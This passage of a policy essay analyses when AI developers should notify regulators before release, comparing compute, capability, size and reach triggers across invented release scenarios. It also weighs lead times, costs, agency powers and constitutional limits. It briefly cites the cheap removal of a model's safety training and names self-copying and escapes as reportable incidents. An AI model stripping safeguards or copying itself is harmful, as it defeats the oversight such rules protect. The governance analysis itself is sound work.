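A threshold that rises with the largest training run would keep the workload steadier. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of that would now be 5 × 10^25. The original Tarn 3, at 3.6 × 10^25, would fall just below it. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, the threshold would reach 2.5 × 10^26 in a year, but Tarn 3 would be just as able to break into hospital software. A moving threshold is a sensible way to decide which models an agency should study most closely, but a fixed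 one is safer for requiring a short notice.

### Distillation, reasoning and longer thinking

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that this and similar ways of reusing a model can save up to about 90% of the training compute. A model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, might then need only 10^25, the EU's. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for this saving when calculating a model's compute. Their estimates are rough because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

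Reasoning training is a form of post-training that teaches a pre-trained model to work through problems step by step. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of the compute total because it usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. That advice is now out of date. OpenAI broke its pattern of ever larger pre-training runs with GPT-5 in 2025, and developers now get much of their progress from later stages. The EU and California were right to count post-training, but even a full count can miss a good reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 in early 2025, is not on Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, although o1 is.

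A user can also make a model more capable after release by giving it more computing power for each answer, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform as well as one trained with 10^26.

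If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the improved answer would cost between $1 and $10. That is too expensive for a free chatbot, but a criminal who needs one working attack on a hospital could easily afford it. The price is also falling. Epoch finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has dropped by a factor of at least nine each year.

This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model as capable as GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more computing power, because its performance would level off until researchers found better methods. The paper also explains that regulators can't easily add this computing power to the training total, because the result would depend on how someone used the model as well as on the model itself. The count is even harder for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their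 own. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that one agent may store results that another later uses without knowing where they came from.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that compute thresholds are still useful for pre-screening models but can't govern what happens after training. That seems right, so a notice rule needs at least one other trigger.

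### Developer size

Revenue is even easier to check than compute, and a company usually knows in advance whether the rule will apply to it. A size trigger also keeps small companies exempt as training gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million in 2024, and they cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, the same run would cost roughly $3.5 million in 2026, which many start-ups could afford.

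Revenue indicates how much paperwork a company can handle, but an attack on a hospital is no less dangerous when it is carried out using a start-up's model. Company size should therefore affect how long a notice has to be and whether the company pays a fee, but not whether the company must give notice of a dangerous model.

### Tested ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds are the easiest to measure but the least closely related to harm. Risk thresholds limit the likelihood of harm directly. US aviation rules, for example, allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. Capability thresholds fall between the two. The paper recommends setting risk thresholds first, using them to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

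Suppose a regulator will accept a 2% chance a year that criminals use a model to shut down a hospital. If 20 gangs are likely to try, each gang's chance of success must stay below about 0.1%. Testers would then look for the score on a hacking test that corresponds to that chance. If 100 gangs try, that limit falls to 0.02%. Nobody knows how many gangs will try, which is why Koessler and colleagues don't want a risk estimate alone to settle a decision.

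They also suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator. The threshold for notice should be lower than the one for extra safeguards, so that the board or regulator hears before the danger is fully developed. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 could find flaws in a browser but couldn't yet turn them into a complete attack. A model like that would be a good candidate for notice. If the ability turns out to be harmless, the company has lost little more than the time it took to write the notice.

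### Changes and reach

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. A modification trigger based on compute, such as the EU's one-third rule for companies that change someone else's model, will therefore miss most upgrades. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. They argue that tests of an open-weight model therefore reveal little about the versions other people make from it.

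Giving a model new tools may require no additional training. A model that could only write instructions becomes much more dangerous once it can also carry them out on other computers and remember what it has tried. The European Commission has described its thinking on AI agents as preliminary.

Reach covers who can use a model and what they can do with it. A company knows exactly when some changes in reach will happen, because it chooses when to admit new customers or publish the weights. The number of users is a much later signal. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but a new chatbot has no users when notice would be most useful.

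The Commission's research arm has published a study of reach as a criterion for systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, in an internal document from early 2026, the Commission listed the rules on designation criteria as work it had made a lower priority. This delay matters because designation is the EU's main way of reaching a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

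### Six releases under five sets of rules

To compare the rules, take these six invented cases:

- **New flagship:** Tarn trains Tarn 4 with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it to everyone.
- **Cheap upgrade:** Tarn gives the original Tarn 3 another 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP of training, 1% of the original amount, which makes it better at hacking.
- **Small firm's open weights:** Pell, a start-up with $20 million in revenue, distils a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights.
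- **Partner-only preview:** Tarn offers a model the size of Tarn 4 to a dozen American companies for use in their business, and to nobody else.
- **Internal model:** Tarn trains another model of that size, which only its staff will ever use.
- **Old model, new tools:** A year after launch, Tarn connects Tarn 4 to laboratory equipment.

We assume that Tarn has signed the EU's Code, counts as a large developer in the United States, and takes part in the voluntary federal preview. We also assume that the three state laws are fully in force and that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Tarn is too small to fall under the Act's provisions on outside verifiers, and its own safety policy resembles OpenAI's from April 2025.

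| Release | EU | States | Federal preview | FRONTIER Act | Company policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship | Commission, usually before training, and AI Office by launch | Public, by launch | Agencies, up to 30 days before partners | Government and public, by launch | Executives, before launch |
| Cheap upgrade | AI Office, possibly a week after launch | Nobody | Agencies, if Tarn submits it | Nobody | Executives, if tests reveal the skill |
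| Small firm's open weights | Nobody, unless the Commission designates the model | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, as Pell has no policy |
| Partner-only preview | Probably nobody | Public, by the day partners get access | Agencies, up to 30 days before partners | Government by that day, and usually the public | Executives, before partners get access |
| Internal model | Probably nobody | California and Illinois, in a periodic summary | Nobody | Government, in a periodic summary | Executives, if Tarn rates it Critical |
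| Old model, new tools | AI Office, possibly a week after launch | Public, by launch, if Tarn considers the change substantial | Probably nobody | Government and public, by launch | Executives, if Tarn tests it again |

Tarn's directors don't appear in the table because, under such a policy, they could hear about any of the six afterwards.

The first four columns of rules contain 24 combinations of release and outside recipient. The developer has to tell an outsider before launch day in only one of them, the EU's notice about the flagship. The flagship is also the release least likely to surprise officials, since they will already be watching Tarn for its next big model.

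The low-compute upgrade to Tarn 3 shows how much the level of a compute threshold matters. Tarn has to report it in the EU because Tarn 3 was already above 10^25 FLOP, but the state laws and the FRONTIER Act don't cover it because the model's total compute is still far below 10^26. If Tarn had upgraded Tarn 4 instead, the Act would probably have required a new report, and the state laws would have left the decision to report largely to Tarn's policy.

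No trigger requires advance notice of Pell's model, although it is the only one of the six that its developer can't withdraw. It falls below the compute thresholds, its developer falls below the size thresholds, and the federal preview exempts open weights.

### An illustration: 40 releases, four of them dangerous

In an invented example, developers release 40 models in a year, and four are dangerous. A compute trigger flags 30 of the models, including three of the dangerous ones. A capability test flags eight, also including three of the dangerous ones. The test's other five flags are false alarms, four of them for models above the compute threshold.

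A legislature could require notice when either trigger applies, or only when both do. The results depend on whether the two triggers miss the same dangerous release:

| Notice is due when | Both miss the same release | They miss different releases |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is high | 30 notices, 3 dangerous releases caught | 30 notices, 3 caught |
| The test is positive | 8 notices, 3 caught | 8 notices, 3 caught |
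| Both apply | 7 notices, 3 caught | 6 notices, 2 caught |
| Either applies | 31 notices, 3 caught | 32 notices, 4 caught |

If the triggers miss different releases, an "either" rule catches every dangerous release and requires two more notices than compute alone. If they miss the same one, the rule adds a notice without catching another dangerous release. If the release each trigger missed were random, both would miss the same one a quarter of the time, so an "either" rule would miss an average of one dangerous release every four years instead of one a year.

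In practice, the two triggers probably miss more of the same releases than that. A firm like Pell has little compute and may also have few people who know how to test for hacking, so the triggers could both miss its release for related reasons. A second trigger helps most when it depends on something other than the firm's resources, such as a test that the agency supplies.

In this example, the test catches as many dangerous releases as compute does with 22 fewer notices, but someone has to test all 40 models to find the eight that require notice. Heim and Koessler's filter reduces this work by testing only the 30 models with high compute. For decisions about safeguards, that makes it a "both" rule, because a dangerous model below the compute threshold is never tested.

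### The combination that misses least

The best rule would require notice when any of the following applies:

- the model's training compute, including post-training, passes 10^25 FLOP
- tests find an early-warning ability, or the developer can't rule one out, whatever the model's size
- a model that has already required notice gets powerful new tools, a new group of users or open weights

Toh and Jain use the same logic to decide who should have access to a model. They assess the model's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and the most worrying of these determines how strict the controls are.

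Developers would also need to be required to test their models, or the second condition would reward them for not testing. The requirement could start at 10^24 FLOP and use a short set of hacking and biology tests from the agency, which developers would repeat after any fine-tune or new tool. Pell would then have to test its model before publishing it. By mid-2025, the requirement would have covered between 33 models, the number Epoch had found above 10^25 FLOP, and 324 or more, the number above 10^23.

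A notice based only on compute could be a single page, with a full file required when a test is positive. In the illustration where the triggers miss different releases, the agency would get eight full files and 24 single pages. One of those pages would be about a dangerous model but wouldn't reveal the danger, so someone would still have to find it. If the agency picked six of the 24 models at random and tested them thoroughly, it would have a one in four chance of including the dangerous one.

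The best argument against this combination is that its extra duties fall mainly on developers who were never likely to cause the harm. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models. A foreign developer can publish weights online without filing anything, and an American hospital will be just as exposed. Pell would have to spend time and money on tests that its foreign competitors skip. Critics can also point out that Epoch's polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, even though Fable 5 was released in between. Such a poll would hardly register an attack on a few hospitals, but it suggests that some of the more alarming predictions were premature.

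This is a strong objection to the testing duty for small developers, which a legislature should drop first if it has to drop part of the rule. It is a much weaker objection to the rest of the rule. Tarn already runs these tests on its large models, so repeating them after an upgrade and sending the agency a page would take it very little extra work.

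## How early the notice comes and what the recipient can do with it

Thirty days is usually long enough for an agency to find a serious problem and for others to start fixing it. Giving that much notice puts little burden on the developer if it files while still preparing the launch. But the notice is much less useful if the agency has too few testers or no power to act on what they find.

### From four days late to 90 days early

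The table applies lead times from AI and other industries to Tarn 3, counting from general access on 1 June. The agency again needs 13 days to find the danger to hospitals.

| Lead time | Existing example | File due | Agency finds the problem | Time left for hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four business days after | Form 8-K | 7 June | 20 June | None |
| Release day | State AI laws | 1 June | 14 June | None |
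| Ten business days before | Futures exchanges' rule changes | 17 May | 30 May | 2 days |
| 21 days before | OpenAI's notice to California of a change of control | 11 May | 24 May | 8 days |
| 30 days before | Mergers | 2 May | 15 May | 17 days |
| 90 days before | Medical devices | 3 March | 16 March | 77 days |

An official can read a report and send questions about it within a few days, but repeating the company's tests takes longer. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, testers have to try many set-ups to bring out a model's full abilities, then go through hundreds of pages of its reasoning, partly to check whether it failed only because a question was flawed.

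Two weeks' notice is enough for a board but too short for hospitals, because the maker of their software has to write a fix before each hospital can install it. With 30 days' notice, if the maker takes ten days to write the fix, hospitals have 20 days to install it.

Ninety days' notice would make Tarn's file due two days after training ends, when Tarn has few results to report. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, address this problem by asking for several versions of the same report. In their voluntary scheme, a company would ideally send the first at least a month before training and a fuller one at least a month before deployment.

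Lead time is also wasted if the file doesn't reach the right people. According to the Institute for Progress, the US agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

### What a wait costs

Suppose a new model would earn Tarn $20 million a day for 300 days, until a successor replaces it. That comes to $6 billion. If the successor arrives on schedule however late the launch, Tarn loses $20 million for good with each day of waiting. If the successor slips by the same number of days, Tarn still earns the whole $6 billion, but later, and loses only the interest. At 10% a year, a 30-day delay would then cost about $49 million:

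0.10 × (30 ÷ 365) × $6 billion ≈ $49 million

| Wait | All delayed revenue lost | A quarter lost, the rest postponed | All postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $280 million | $87 million | $23 million |
| 30 days | $600 million | $187 million | $49 million |
| 90 days | $1.8 billion | $561 million | $148 million |

A 30-day wait therefore costs between 1% and 10% of the model's lifetime revenue. The share depends mostly on competitors. Tarn will probably lose a customer who signs a year's contract with a rival during the wait, but a customer who keeps using its older model will upgrade when the new one arrives.

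These figures assume that the model is ready to sell on the day Tarn files, which is rarely true. Tarn finishes its first tests of Tarn 3 on 15 March and doesn't plan to open general access until 1 June. A 14-day or 30-day wait starting on 15 March would end well before the launch and cost nothing. A 90-day wait would end on 13 June, 12 days after the planned launch, and cost at most $240 million for a model with these earnings.

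The table leaves out what customers and defenders lose while they can't use the model, as well as the benefit of waiting. A wait that costs $187 million would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $2 billion attack by a little over nine percentage points.

### What to put in the file

A regulator needs enough detail to check the company's conclusions, and directors need enough to challenge management's plan:

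| | Regulator's file | Directors' file |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Who gets access, when and in which countries | What management wants to do, and the last date to stop it |
| Abilities | Results of every test for dangerous abilities, with the number of attempts | Thresholds the model has crossed or might have crossed |
| Testing | Who ran the tests, for how long and with what skills | What the staff had no time to test |
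| Safeguards | How they work, and known ways around them | Whether the safety staff think they are good enough, with any objections in full |
| Incidents | Escapes, break-ins and near misses | The same events in brief, and what management did about them |
| Fallback | Someone who can restrict the model at any hour | How quickly the company could withdraw the model, and what a delay would cost |

Kolt and colleagues provide checklists for two of the most worrying subjects, cybersecurity and biology. For cybersecurity, they want any evidence that a model can discover flaws and turn them into attacks, write malware or copy itself. For biology, they ask how much the model adds to methods that don't use AI, how many testers took part and what expertise the testers had. These details matter because "the model failed our hacking test" could describe one attempt by a junior engineer or a thousand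 attempts by specialists.

Governments sometimes ask for access to the model instead of a report. Mulani and Whittlestone argue that governments need both, because a report can include tests the government can't run itself, facts nobody could learn by using the model, and information from before training ends. Access helps most when testers can see what the model does without its safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

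### Secrecy and duplicate filings

Kolt and colleagues would limit leaks by sending the most dangerous findings to only some agencies. Reports shared with competitors could omit the company's name. Mulani and Whittlestone would let only a few trusted officials see the full file. They would also have the company and the agency agree beforehand on what the agency may share.

That agreement should always let the agency warn whoever can repair a flaw. On 15 May the agency could then tell the maker of the hospital software where the weakness is, without mentioning Tarn or its model.

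Security clearances cause a similar problem. If the agency finds the flaw with a classified test, most of Tarn's engineers may not be allowed to read the result. The agency should have to give them an unclassified description detailed enough to work from.

Companies also worry that a frank report could be used against them in court. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for leading developers, complains that unclear law on what companies may share undermines their efforts to share information. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report. That protection should cover the act of reporting but not any carelessness the report reveals. Otherwise, a company could escape liability for a known danger by reporting it.

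Filing in several countries increases both the work and the risk of a leak. If five agencies hold the file and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 5%. Filing on different dates also causes delays. If Tarn files in Washington on 2 May and in a second country with the same 30-day rule on 10 May, it can't launch in both until 9 June.

A common file with short national annexes would help, and so would joint testing, which CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have already tried (NIST). Political agreement may be harder, because CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*).

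### Five powers, from filing to blocking

| Power | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| File the notice | A record for later investigations | Nobody acts before launch |
| Ask questions | Details the company left out | The company can answer slowly, unless the waiting period stops until it replies |
| Test the model | Problems the company never noticed | The company can launch anyway |
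| Extend the wait | Time for repairs | The agency can keep extending to avoid a decision |
| Block the release | Protection when no quick repair exists | Officials can demand unrelated concessions |

An agency needs at least the third power to help with Tarn 3, because Tarn hasn't noticed the danger and so couldn't describe it if asked. CAISI can test models, but only by agreement. The Next Web points out that CAISI's testing has no basis in statute and gives the government no power to block a release.

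The Center for Data Innovation considers this a strength, and contrasts a collaborative US government with an adversarial EU. Companies may well be more candid with testers who can't punish them. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the licence requirement on Fable 5, so a company can't be sure its test results will stay with the testers. Britain is a better example of the collaborative approach. Its institute's reviews are entirely voluntary, and companies cooperate because they find them useful, according to *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*.

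For most releases, the agency should be able to ask questions, test the model and extend the wait once, by perhaps 14 days, if it gives written reasons. That extension would give the hospitals 31 days to install repairs instead of 17.

### China: a filing that works as approval

China requires companies to file with the government before they launch generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. A company that builds, fine-tunes or runs its own model must file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A company whose app calls a model that has already been filed only has to register the app with a local office.

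MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services that had completed a filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. By 30 June 2026 the total had reached 988, an average of 40 more a month, and another 598 apps or functions had registered (AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*). The regulator can clearly handle a large number of filings, but these totals leave out companies that gave up or are still waiting.

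A service must display its model's name and its filing or registration number. App stores check compliance before listing a service, and the regulator can take down public services that haven't filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) traces China's system to a much less demanding 2022 registry, where companies originally registered algorithms after deploying them. Regulators then began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on "core socialist values".

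If a company can't launch until the regulator issues it a number, and the regulator decides when to issue one, the regulator can block the release by not responding, even though the law calls the process a filing. A legislature that wants only notice should make the waiting period start automatically, give the agency a few days to say what is missing from the file, and require it to publish the grounds for any objection.

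Loesel fears that a US review would expand in the same way. Officials might first ask for safeguards against cyber weapons, and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel would rather have companies voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. OpenAI did roughly that with GPT-5.6 and still ended up waiting for approval that no law required. A statute with a firm deadline might protect companies better than a voluntary system without one.

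### Is a waiting period a prior restraint?

In the United States, delaying a release could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) interpret the case as requiring the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

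In 1979 a court blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. An order against open weights would end the same way once someone had copied them.

Whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled. In the 1990s a federal court treated an academic's encryption program as speech because researchers communicate through code. Mark and Scher think this reasoning probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read.

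Critics can reply that a language model exists to produce text, so its function and its speech are hard to separate. Safety tests may also lead developers to change what a model says about other subjects. If a court agreed that the rule restricted particular content, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could show this for a rule about help with biological weapons. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

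Even if releasing a model is speech, a licensing scheme can survive a First Amendment challenge if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify each refusal. A 30-day wait that ends automatically does well on speed. The current US preview falls short on clear standards because its threshold is secret. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the Pentagon has already violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for being uncooperative. Published criteria would make such retaliation harder to hide, whether or not the courts agree with the EFF.

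A notice requirement would still face constitutional objections without a waiting period. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that forcing companies to disclose information may also violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test case. A confidential, factual notice to an agency is probably safer than a public statement, because the company doesn't have to tell its customers anything it disagrees with.

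### Can the agencies keep up?

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies began submitting models in 2024, so CAISI has averaged roughly two evaluations a month. Testing all 40 new models forecast to exceed the EU's threshold in 2027 would require more than three a month.

If each model takes a team 13 days to test, one team can test 28 a year and two can test 56. But releases tend to cluster. If four models arrive on the same day, two teams will finish the last pair after 26 days. With a 30-day waiting period, that leaves four days for repairs.

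CAISI has little money to hire more teams. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year. The president's proposed budget for 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI. Representative Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). At the institute's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, the $10 million Congress provided for 2026 would pay for about 28 people, with nothing left for computing power.

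That $10 million is about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so the British budget would be about $80 million. Forty new models a year would give each member of the EU AI Office's 38-person safety team about one to handle, on top of updates, incidents and the models already on the market.

CAISI has also lost some of its independence. The government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News reports that it has no permanent head, that it has stopped publishing its research, and that officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that a White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Being closer to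 the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. But companies and hospitals have less reason to trust its findings if they think politicians could have changed them, and they can't check findings that CAISI doesn't publish.

### Silence and emergencies

If the agency says nothing for 30 days, Tarn should be free to launch, but the agency should still be able to act later on new evidence. If the agency relies on something already in the file, it should have to explain why it didn't object earlier. Under this rule, Anthropic would have been entitled to that explanation if the government had withdrawn Fable 5 over a flaw it knew about before launch.

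Open weights need the opposite default because nobody can recall them. If the notice shows a dangerous ability, the developer should wait for the agency's answer, and a court should be able to order the agency to answer if it misses its deadline.

A developer should also be able to skip the wait when waiting is more dangerous than releasing early, and not only for safety fixes. If criminals are already attacking hospitals and Tarn 3 could help stop them, Tarn should be able to give it to named defenders immediately, for up to 14 days while the agency reviews the file. A rival's launch shouldn't count as an emergency.

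The agency also needs an emergency power for dangers that appear during or after the wait. It should be able to stop a release immediately if people face serious and imminent harm, but only for a short time and with written reasons. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last 45 days, mostly without court review, which is too long for a product that might be replaced in three months. With a 14-day limit instead, if Tarn's safeguards failed on 10 June, the agency could close access that evening and would have until 24 June to persuade a judge to keep it closed.
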